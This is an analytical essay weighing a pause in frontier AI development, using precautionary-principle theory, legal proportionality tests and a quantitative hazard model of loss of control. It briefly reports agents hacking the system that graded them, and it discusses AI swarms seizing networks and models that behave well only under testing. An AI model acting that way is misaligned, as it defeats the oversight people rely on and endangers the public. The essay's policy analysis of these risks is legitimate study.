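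*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) uses Richard Stewart's four versions of the principle, ordered from weakest to strictest. Under the first, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Under the second, regulators keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found harm. The third requires the best available safeguards unless the people responsible can show that there is no appreciable risk, and the fourth bans the activity unless they can show this. Only the fourth resembles a pause. The 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence is close to the fourth version, while a company's promise not to exceed a given capability without suitable protections is more like the second.

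Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he regards as useful truisms. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. An opponent of a pause who says only that nobody has proved the danger makes the same mistake. The weak principle rules out that objection, but it gives no reason to prefer a pause to testing or any other measure.

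He criticizes the strong version of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He argues that it gives no guidance because there are risks on every side, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Applied to AI, it would forbid training the next model, which might lead to a loss of control, and also a national halt, which might leave the lead to a less careful developer. It would even forbid development under strict testing, because some of both risks would remain.

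Manson made a similar objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, the idea that the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for unbelief might be eternal. The standard reply is that some other god might punish people for believing out of prudence. Similarly, any remedy might conceivably lead to catastrophe itself.

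Defenders of precaution think this is unfair. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. In practice, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and one risk is often much larger than the other. For example, banning asbestos was unlikely to cause a disaster on the scale of the lung disease it prevented.

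Randall's reply is less helpful for a pause than for asbestos, because many opponents of a pause say that it could also cause a catastrophe. Some fear that the powers needed to enforce a worldwide halt could enable a permanent tyranny. They may be wrong, but a severity threshold does not exclude their argument. Advocates also cannot leave such side effects out of the decision. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, criticises an attempt to do so in medicine. Giving antibiotics before surgery looks purely precautionary if infection is the only danger considered, but doctors who set a general policy also have to consider resistant bacteria.

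Sunstein thinks strong precaution appeals to people mainly because they look at one danger at a time, usually one that comes easily to mind. It is hard to tell which side of the AI debate this affects more. Extinction by machines is a familiar film plot, and few people can picture a patient who would die because a pause delayed a medicine. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the risk may be easy to dismiss.

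### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a decision rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. It means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

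As a general rule, though, maximin is far too timid. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use it only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
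2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

There is good reason to think that we lack reliable probabilities for AI risk. Estimates of the danger range from the median AI researcher's 5 percent to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, which suggests that nobody has a dependable method. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. The legal scholar Daniel Farber uses runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented catastrophe whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify.

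But people who cannot give a single number can often give a range, and that may be enough. Suppose that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk, and that the delay is as bad as adding half a percentage point of risk. The pause is then worthwhile if the risk is above 5 percent. Someone who is confident only that the risk is between 10 and 25 percent can support the pause without choosing a number or relying on maximin. A range of 1 to 20 percent is not enough, because it includes risks too low to justify the pause.

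Most people care about the gains from AI, and Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". How badly a pause fails the condition that people care little about the lost gains depends on its length. Most people would lose very little from a few weeks' delay, but a treaty ban could last for decades. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about extinction may accept a pause of any length. They would then also have to make almost any sacrifice to avoid every other realistic threat of extinction, and Sunstein warns that a society which did this might have nothing left for less terrible but much more likely dangers.

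Carrying on with AI development clearly has an unacceptable possible outcome. Whether that outcome is realistic is more contested, but most people in this dispute accept that it is. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be realistic, if on little else. However, advocates have to apply the same standard to both sides. If a plausible mechanism and some suggestive experiments are enough to make loss of control a realistic threat, comparable evidence would be enough for the dangers of a pause.

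Of Gardiner's conditions, a pause has the most trouble meeting the guaranteed minimum. In Steel's summary, this condition requires the precaution to ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. No pause can guarantee that, because a temporary pause ends and a treaty can break down. An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the consequences. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding a chemical would save it. Some think the lake will recover without it, and others think it will die even with it. Hansson assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the chemical's side effects.

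The first three columns of this table come from his figures, with a pause in place of the chemical. The last column, which is not his, covers the possibility that the pause causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

| | Only a pause prevents catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way | The pause causes catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
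| Carry on | −12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |

Even without the last column, maximin favours carrying on, because the worst outcome of carrying on is −12 and the worst outcome of pausing is −17, a catastrophe plus the losses from delay. Taken literally, the rule counts against any precaution that has drawbacks and might fail, unless people value the extra time before the disaster more than what they lose by waiting.

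Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, two other writers on precaution, prefer minimax regret, a rule that picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best that anyone could have done in the same circumstances. In the first three columns, the largest regret is 5 for pausing and 7 for carrying on, so the rule favours a pause. With the last column included, the largest regret from pausing rises to 17, and the rule favours carrying on. Both rules still require a judgement about whether a pause might fail or backfire.

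When all of Gardiner's conditions do hold, the choice is easy. Sunstein remarks that people who could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1 might as well pay it. Steel also complains that such cases are too easy, and adds that rules which normally disagree all give the same advice in them, so these cases offer little help once the precaution becomes expensive.

Sunstein's 2024 article is more favorable to precaution than his earlier one. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He wants regulators to consider how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it, which they can often judge roughly without probabilities. A short pause is easier to justify by this standard than a long one,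 provided it would accomplish something.

### Steel's version of proportionality

Steel tries to defend precaution against Sunstein's objection without limiting it to easy cases. He keeps the weak principle, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, and lets the harm, the evidence and the remedy vary from case to case. He limits them by requiring proportionality, which he defines as consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

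One version of the precautionary principle is "if an activity might possibly lead to human extinction, ban it". This counts against training frontier models, but it also counts against a pause, which might possibly lead to extinction by letting reckless developers take the lead, so it cannot consistently justify a pause. Steel proposes raising the standard of evidence only as far as necessary to get a consistent answer, perhaps to "if there is credible scientific evidence that an activity could lead to human extinction, ban it". The principle would then support a pause if the evidence that AI could cause extinction meets the standard and the evidence that a pause could cause it does not.

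This comparison seems right, but its result depends on the kind of pause. A company that delays one training run by a month is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the delay is easy to defend. A unilateral national halt is harder to defend because rivals could plausibly respond in dangerous ways. A global ban largely avoids that problem but requires powers that carry their own dangers.

Steel's principle also requires a pause to be efficient, so it would favour compulsory testing if that met the same safety target at a lower cost. But he adds that nobody should use cost comparisons to turn scientific uncertainty into a reason for endlessly delaying precautions. An opponent of a pause therefore could not insist on a precise estimate of its benefits before agreeing to anything.

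### The legal test of proportionality

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use a more structured test, developed mainly in German law, when a government restricts people's rights or freedoms. A judge asks, in order, whether the measure has a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving that aim, is necessary, and has benefits in balance with the burden it imposes. The measure must pass every stage. American courts have no general test of this kind, but the order of the questions is useful anywhere.

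Suppose a country bans, for two years, any training run that exceeds a compute limit set just above the largest run so far. Preventing a catastrophe is obviously a legitimate aim, so that stage of the proportionality test would need little discussion.

The suitability test requires the ban to contribute at least something to its aim. Inspectors could find the chips that large training runs need, but developers could still improve their algorithms, and foreign companies could carry on. Judges usually set a low standard for suitability, so a few loopholes would not make the ban fail. It would fail if it made a catastrophe more likely overall, which in the earlier notation means (1 − *q*)·*b* > *q·a*.

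A measure is necessary if nothing less restrictive would achieve the aim equally well. A ban defined only by compute would probably fail this requirement, because it would also stop a very large model built purely to forecast the weather, and exempting such models would be less restrictive and about as safe. Compulsory testing is a more serious alternative to a ban. But if a dangerous model could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, testing would protect people less well, and a ban with that exemption would still count as necessary.

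The final stage weighs what the ban achieves against the harm it does, including lost business, restrictions on research and the later arrival of AI's benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ban lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and does harm equivalent to 0.5 points, while testing lowers the risk by 0.9 points and does harm equivalent to 0.1. The ban still counts as necessary because testing protects slightly less, and the ban's benefits exceed its harm. It can therefore pass all four stages, although testing has the larger net benefit, at 0.8 points compared with 0.5. A careful judge might notice that the ban's extra 0.1 points of protection come with 0.4 points of extra harm, but the proportionality test is designed to catch excessive measures, and lawmakers who want the best one have to compare the alternatives directly.

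Judges also tend to defer to governments on technical questions. In 1990 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming and said it would strike down such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". A court's approval of a compute ban would therefore be weak evidence that the ban was wise.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a different list of requirements. It concerns risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, but its requirements are fairly easy to apply to AI.

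| What the Commission requires of a measure | What that would mean for the compute ban |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the chosen level of protection | Lawmakers first decide how much risk they will accept |
| Non-discriminatory | The same limit covers foreign companies and government laboratories doing comparable work |
| Consistent with similar measures | The rules resemble those for other research that could kill large numbers of people |
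| Based on the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting | Officials assess effectiveness and public acceptance as well as money |
| Subject to review | The ban changes as the science does |
| Able to assign responsibility for producing evidence | Developers or a public institute carry out specified safety research |

The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, though it warns that a ban may not be proportional in every case. It also wants the protection of health to take precedence over economic considerations. That priority is less decisive for AI, because delaying AI could also harm health.

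The review requirement fits badly with a pause that ends on a fixed date. The Commission would keep a measure in force for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept. A two-year ban could end while both conditions still held, or continue after researchers had solved the problem. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is closer to the Commission's approach because it makes lifting the ban conditional on scientific consensus. But it does not make anyone responsible for producing the evidence, and without that a provisional ban could easily become permanent.

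### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses the argument when the evidence is inconclusive. Writing against a moratorium in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose noted that governments do not pause most new technologies and concluded that the burden was on the moratorium's supporters. Belrose argued that they should call for one only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its costs, and that a pause would backfire, partly by damaging safety research.

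Advocates of a pause put the burden of proof on developers, as the 2023 letter did and as the Wingspread statement does for environmental risks. Some also expect sceptics to defend their doubts. In *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, the campaign group PauseAI invites anyone who doubts the danger to compare their estimate with those of experts and consider whether they can justify the difference.

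Developers who bear the burden of proof would have to meet a stated standard, which need not be absolute safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that they must prove absolute safety as a common misconception. Advocates are often vague about what the standard should be, and the 2023 letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt" is very demanding for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

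Belrose treats continued development as the default and a ban as the intervention that needs justification, while advocates of a ban treat a world without superintelligence as the default and building it as the intervention. European law has examples of both approaches. Consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. For other products, officials can shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case.

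Belrose is right about most technologies, but that does not show that frontier AI should be treated like them. The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. A drug company can make a new compound and then test it in stages, whereas a ban on training would stop developers from making the model whose safety they must show. This suggests that developers should bear the burden of proof before they release a model rather than before they train it. Advocates of a pause can answer that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous inside the laboratory, in which case a check before release would come too late.

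One practical reason to give developers at least part of the burden of proof is that they have the best access to their own models. Another, noted by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, is that companies that must show safety have an incentive to study it, while companies whose products count as safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to investigate. Arcuri would split the burden, asking advocates of regulation for some evidence of serious harm and developers for information about what they are building.

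Developers' critics also have some historical support. Steel examined cases of supposedly excessive precaution by regulators and found that many involved no regulation, while most of the others involved mild measures that were easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Long delays in dealing with real hazards have done much more damage. But a two-year halt to a major industry is a far larger intervention than a warning label, so this record does not show that a mistaken pause would do little harm.

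If the evidence is thin on both sides, Belrose's rule leads to continued development and the advocates' rule leads to a halt, on exactly the same facts. The choice of rule then determines the outcome and needs its own defence. The natural defence is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *S* be the cost of stopping when carrying on would have been better, and *L* the cost of carrying on when stopping would have been better. Stopping has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is the right choice is greater than

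*S / (S + L)*

If wrongly carrying on would be nine times as bad as wrongly stopping, a 10 percent chance that stopping is right is enough to justify it, which in effect puts the burden of proof on developers. If a mistaken pause could itself lead to catastrophe, the two errors might be equally bad, and the threshold would be 50 percent. Belrose's demand for a clear advantage implies a threshold above 50 percent, which makes sense only if a mistaken pause would be the worse error or if government coercion needs a stronger justification than private activity does. People therefore often disagree about the burden of proof because they disagree about what a pause would do.

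Thin evidence can also justify measures short of a ban. Sunstein suggested in 2003 that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Randall thinks a good remedy should produce evidence as well as protection, and he would accept a lower standard of proof for one that is likely to do so. On that view, the case for a pause is stronger if developers must run specified safety experiments during it, and weaker if it stops them from building the models needed for the most informative experiments.

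## Whether extra time would reduce the danger

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when campaigners asked for a pause, because the models were too weak to be worth studying. They could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Working on their alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong with it. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models become critically capable and they used that time for alignment.

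Amodei also became more worried, partly because he believes AI has been improving much faster since about last summer as it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. His other reason is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

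Those are reasons to think the danger is greater, whereas Amodei's point about the gold mine is a reason to think extra time would be more useful. It therefore raises *a*, the amount of risk that a successful pause or slowdown would remove. If he had only become more frightened, his 2023 objection would still apply.

The argument is convenient for the head of a company that spent those three years building stronger models. It could also be repeated indefinitely, since someone in 2029 could say the same about the models of 2026. But researchers now have real examples of the behaviour they want to prevent, which they mostly lacked in 2023.

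Amodei (2026) accepts that extra time would help, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that AI's benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

### State risk and step risk

What a pause achieves depends on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accrues for each month a model is in use. For example, a model that might escape its developers' control has another chance to do so every month it runs. Step risk accrues with each advance to a stronger model, such as training one whose goals and abilities nobody yet knows. In the simplest version of the idea, step risk depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

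A pause in training stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues because companies keep running the models they already have. When the pause ends, developers face the same steps as before. If they learned nothing during the pause, they have postponed the step risk and added some months of state risk, but they may have reduced both if they learned how to make every later model safer. The gain depends on safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

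Pacing is different because the steps continue. Developers spread the same advances over more months, so the total step risk stays the same and the state risk goes up, unless they use the time to learn.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei's plan is to slow to about 50, a figure Häggström revised to 85 after the follow-up essay. Häggström wants to stop the car. All the danger in the comparison is step risk, and a slower car still reaches the edge eventually. Stopping doesn't remove the canyon, but it helps if the fog lifts or if someone gets out and finds the edge. Slowing to 50 also gives the driver more time to react, which is roughly how Amodei hopes the extra time will help safety research.

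### Gan's model of a pause

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models these ideas mathematically. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The starting point has not been reached yet. In August, median forecasts for it from members of the AI Futures Project ranged from 2027 to 2030.

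A single lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among three uses. At full speed, half goes to making models stronger, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later model. The monthly rate at which people lose control of AI for good, provided they have not already lost it, is

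*hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)*

where *F* is the capability of the best model, *h* is the state risk of running a model of that capability for a month, and *k* is the step risk for each unit of capability gained. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent, slightly below 12 percent because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. At full speed, *H* is 1.386 and the probability is 75 percent.

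The AI Futures Project assumed that 75 percent "for the sake of example" and guessed that a good system of outside risk assessment could reduce it to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at month 0, then works backwards to calculate that a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to turn 75 percent into 40. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input to Gan's model, not evidence that a pause would work. Gan calls such figures "judgments, not estimates" and points out that nobody has measured safety productivity in these units.

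The model is more useful for finding out how the value of a pause changes with its inputs. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, a short pause lowers the risk when

*m × A > w*

where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the model already running. At month 0, *m × A* is about 0.119 and *w* is only 0.00235, because the first model is not very dangerous. A pause at that point would break even if safety research were a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes.

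Late pauses are much worse. Three quarters of the danger of developing at full speed comes in the last three months, when the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining hazard. At the assumed productivity, a pause does harm if it begins after a cutoff between months 14.8 and 16.7, depending on how much computing power the lab gives to safety during the pause.

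The next table applies Gan's formula for a 12-month pause at month 0 to other levels of productivity and to a risk estimate of 10 percent. The calculation holds computing power constant during the pause and keeps the lab's safety research at its usual 5 percent.

| Safety productivity | Risk after the pause if it would otherwise be 75% | Risk after the pause if it would otherwise be 10% |
|---|---|---|
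| None | 75.7% | 10.2% |
| A quarter of Gan's figure | 66.6% | 8.0% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57.2% | 6.2% |
| Gan's figure | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17.1% | 1.4% |

At Gan's figure, *a* is 35 percentage points for someone who starts at 75 percent and about 6 points for someone who starts at 10 percent, so both would cut their estimate of the risk by roughly half or more. The worst case in the table is a small increase only because this pause comes early and nothing goes wrong with it.

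If the lab moves the computing power it uses for capability research into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a year's pause leaves a risk of 15 percent instead of 40 percent.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit delay to 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

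Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times that, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the regulator allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

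One policy comes fairly close to this limit. The lab devotes all its computing power to safety for a year, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so following that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab puts the rest into more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The lab can keep both promises under this policy if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed figure. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

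The gap between 0.57 and 0.69 is the 21 percent margin that Gan reports. It measures how far this policy is from the theoretical minimum, not the margin of error on the risk. Nobody knows whether another policy would work between the two values. The margin also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If only half of the knowledge carries over, the policy needs more than twice the theoretical minimum, and slightly more than the productivity Gan assumes.

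### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan's most surprising result is that a pause lowers the risk even if safety research achieves nothing and computing power keeps growing. A 12-month pause starting at month 0 adds 0.00235 of cumulative hazard per month while the lab waits, or 0.0282 in total, but reduces later hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

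The reduction in risk comes from spending less time running each dangerous model, not from research. The lab resumes with four times the computing power, so it moves through the later stages faster than it would have and finishes only 5.2 months late. The first row of the table above has the opposite sign because computing power does not grow in that case, so the lab cannot catch up.

If the pause starts later, the lab has to keep running a more dangerous model while it waits, and the reduction in risk afterwards hardly changes. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

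This result should not reassure anyone very much, because many critics fear a burst of rapid progress after a pause. The burst helps in Gan's model because step risk is proportional to speed, so a lab that makes five advances in one month runs the same total step risk as a lab that takes a year over them. Gan accepts that the catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. This seems likely to some degree in practice, since staff who have to test five new models in a month will probably miss problems that they would have found in a year. If so, part or all of the 0.201 benefit would disappear, and the burst might even be harmful.

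### How much a year or two would accomplish

Amodei's optimism about an extra year or two is the most important part of his argument and the hardest to check. Lifland (2026) disagrees with it on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

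The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, and a fall from 75 to 40 percent would be a great reduction that still left an enormous risk. By Gan's formula, at the assumed productivity and with the usual 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety, a pause at month 0 would have to last almost four years to bring the risk down to 5 percent. At half that productivity, no pause would bring it that low, because the risk from running the existing model during the wait would itself exceed 5 percent. People who want a very low risk therefore need either far more research effort or a pause that also restricts existing models.

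Pessimism about safety research is not always a reason for a longer pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that launching superintelligence early is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because a long wait achieves little. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. His model is based on the life expectancy of people alive today, but the reasoning about research applies more widely. The exception is when the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. The best choice in his model is then never to launch, which is close to the position of Yudkowsky and Soares.

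The productivity of safety research may also change as AI improves. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan tests a version of this in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades. The best start for a year's pause then moves from month 0 to month 9.2, and the remaining risk is 27 percent instead of 30. In this model, starting somewhat early makes little difference, but waiting too long can make a pause harmful.

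A pause may also delay dangerous AI by much less than the length of the pause. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" and saying that it was mainly for improving security and alignment. Lifland's group estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic may still use the six weeks to protect that particular model better, but the pause shouldn't be counted as six more weeks for the industry to prepare for dangerous AI.

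### Whether a pause would damage safety research

Gan's model doesn't include rivals taking the lead or regulators making mistakes, so it leaves out much of *b*, the risk that a failed pause adds. Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would increase the danger by making alignment research worse, causing a faster jump in capability later, and moving development to less careful people.

The argument about research starts from the need for feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have confined alignment researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well. Belrose also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They produced a great deal of theory that Belrose thought turned out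 to be useless or misleading.

Amodei's claim about bacteria is much the same argument, and he agrees with Belrose about 2023. But the argument now supports the opposite conclusion about a short pause. Researchers who stopped training new models today would still have the models of 2026, which visibly misbehave in ways that matter. The years before 2020 are a poor comparison because researchers had nothing like them to experiment on.

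Belrose's objection gets stronger as a pause gets longer. Researchers may eventually learn most of what current models can teach them, and some failures may appear only in stronger models. Gan's figures give a rough idea of the effect. If half of the knowledge from early models is useless by the end, a one-year pause at month 0 with extra safety research leaves a risk of about 31 percent, roughly double the 15 percent if all of it carries over. On these assumptions, the pause is still far better than none.

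Belrose also thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so banning one will obstruct the other. The AI Futures Project accepts that regulators would find them very hard to tell apart. It suggests letting companies do safety research during a slowdown if they publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this research to improve its models would then share the improvement with its competitors. Publication could also make the research less useful, because companies would not want to run experiments that reveal their best methods.

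### Compute overhang

Belrose's second worry is the compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause. Belrose calculated that chips get twice as good for the same price every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. A sudden jump in capability afterwards would be dangerous because developers could not use well-tested models from one generation to help check the next.

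An overhang could build up much faster than that. Companies buy more chips as well as better ones, and if their computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows 16-fold in two years. They might buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, but most proposals let them keep selling access to existing ones, which would still give them a good reason to buy. Researchers could also keep finding more efficient algorithms, and companies could stockpile training data for use after the pause.

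One answer is to limit the growth of computing power as well as training, and another is to limit how fast developers may use that computing power after the pause. Gan's policy of learning first and developing later takes the second approach, since the lab resumes at its old pace and uses the spare computing power for safety work. The overhang then becomes an advantage, if somebody can make the lab stick to the plan.

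An overhang is much harder to prevent if the pause collapses, because nobody can then enforce a gradual restart. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international agreement, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which could last only about a year before rivals caught up.

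In 2023 Belrose expected AI to improve gradually by default, so that a pause would disrupt fairly safe progress. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, progress without a pause is less gradual than Belrose expected, which weakens this part of the case against pausing. However, it also means that developers could use an overhang more quickly.

### Displacement and the failed pause

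Like Karnofsky, Belrose expected a partial pause to send researchers abroad and leave loopholes for companies to exploit. Belrose added that illegal labs would rent foreign hardware, and that the researchers who joined foreign companies would be those who cared least about safety.

The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms, so a halt in the United States would slow them too. A short national pause might therefore shift little frontier work to other countries, though a long one would shift more as foreign companies caught up.

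Bostrom lists many ways a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Belrose also raises several of them, including the overhang and the shift to less scrupulous developers. One supporter of a pause answered Bostrom's list point by point. The next table gives Bostrom's main additions to Belrose's argument, with that supporter's replies.

| What Bostrom fears | The reply |
|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later | Perhaps true of 2023, but unlikely in 2026 |
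| Compliance paperwork crowds out real safety work, or an exemption for national security moves AI into the military | Then the pause has failed |
| A recession makes countries more hostile to one another | The world economy does not depend on AI that nobody has built |
| People remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce | More advanced AI may add dangers instead |
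| Enforcement pushes governments towards totalitarianism | Governments already control nuclear and chemical materials without it |
| Society loses the chance to get used to weaker AI first | Existing AI stays in use |
| The campaign for a pause provokes AI companies into sidelining safety researchers | Companies are doing this already |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | A serious pause would end when there was consensus, not on a fixed date |

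Current evidence bears on only a few of these. After the incidents of 2026, people are less likely to see a pause as pointless, since campaigners can now point to something that went wrong. The incidents also show that existing AI carries some state risk, which supports Bostrom's concern about longer exposure. But both sides are guessing about whether better AI would reduce the other dangers. The comparison with nuclear materials is somewhat encouraging, although controlling them does not require governments to watch for new algorithms. Nobody has evidence about how a long AI pause would end, and a rule that requires consensus before restarting could easily produce the permanent ban that Bostrom fears.

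The least convincing reply is that a leaky pause has simply failed. A failed attempt does not discredit a pause that works, but someone deciding whether to attempt one has to count the failures too, which is why the earlier calculation includes (1 − *q*)·*b*. Advocates can fairly insist that many failures would be harmless. If governments negotiate a treaty and nobody signs it, *b* is close to zero, but it could be large if they sign the treaty, keep it for three years while chips accumulate, and then abandon it in a crisis.

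The size of *b* therefore depends partly on how the pause is designed. A long pause is less risky if governments can limit both the growth of computing power and the speed of the restart. If they can do neither, a short pause is safer, but researchers have to produce useful safety work quickly.

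## What delay would cost

A pause is worthwhile only if the danger it removes exceeds *d*, the loss from waiting. Much of that loss may be medical. If advanced AI would cure diseases that kill people today, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a pause. Everyone else would wait longer for higher incomes and better AI services. The delay to these benefits depends on the scope of the pause, since scientists could still use existing models in drug research if only training stopped.

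The size of *d* also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, people who will never be born if humanity dies out count too, which makes extinction far worse and a few years of delay a small loss by comparison.

### Life expectancy with superintelligence

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks whether superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence and everyone now alive will die eventually. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play that game is safe.

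The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

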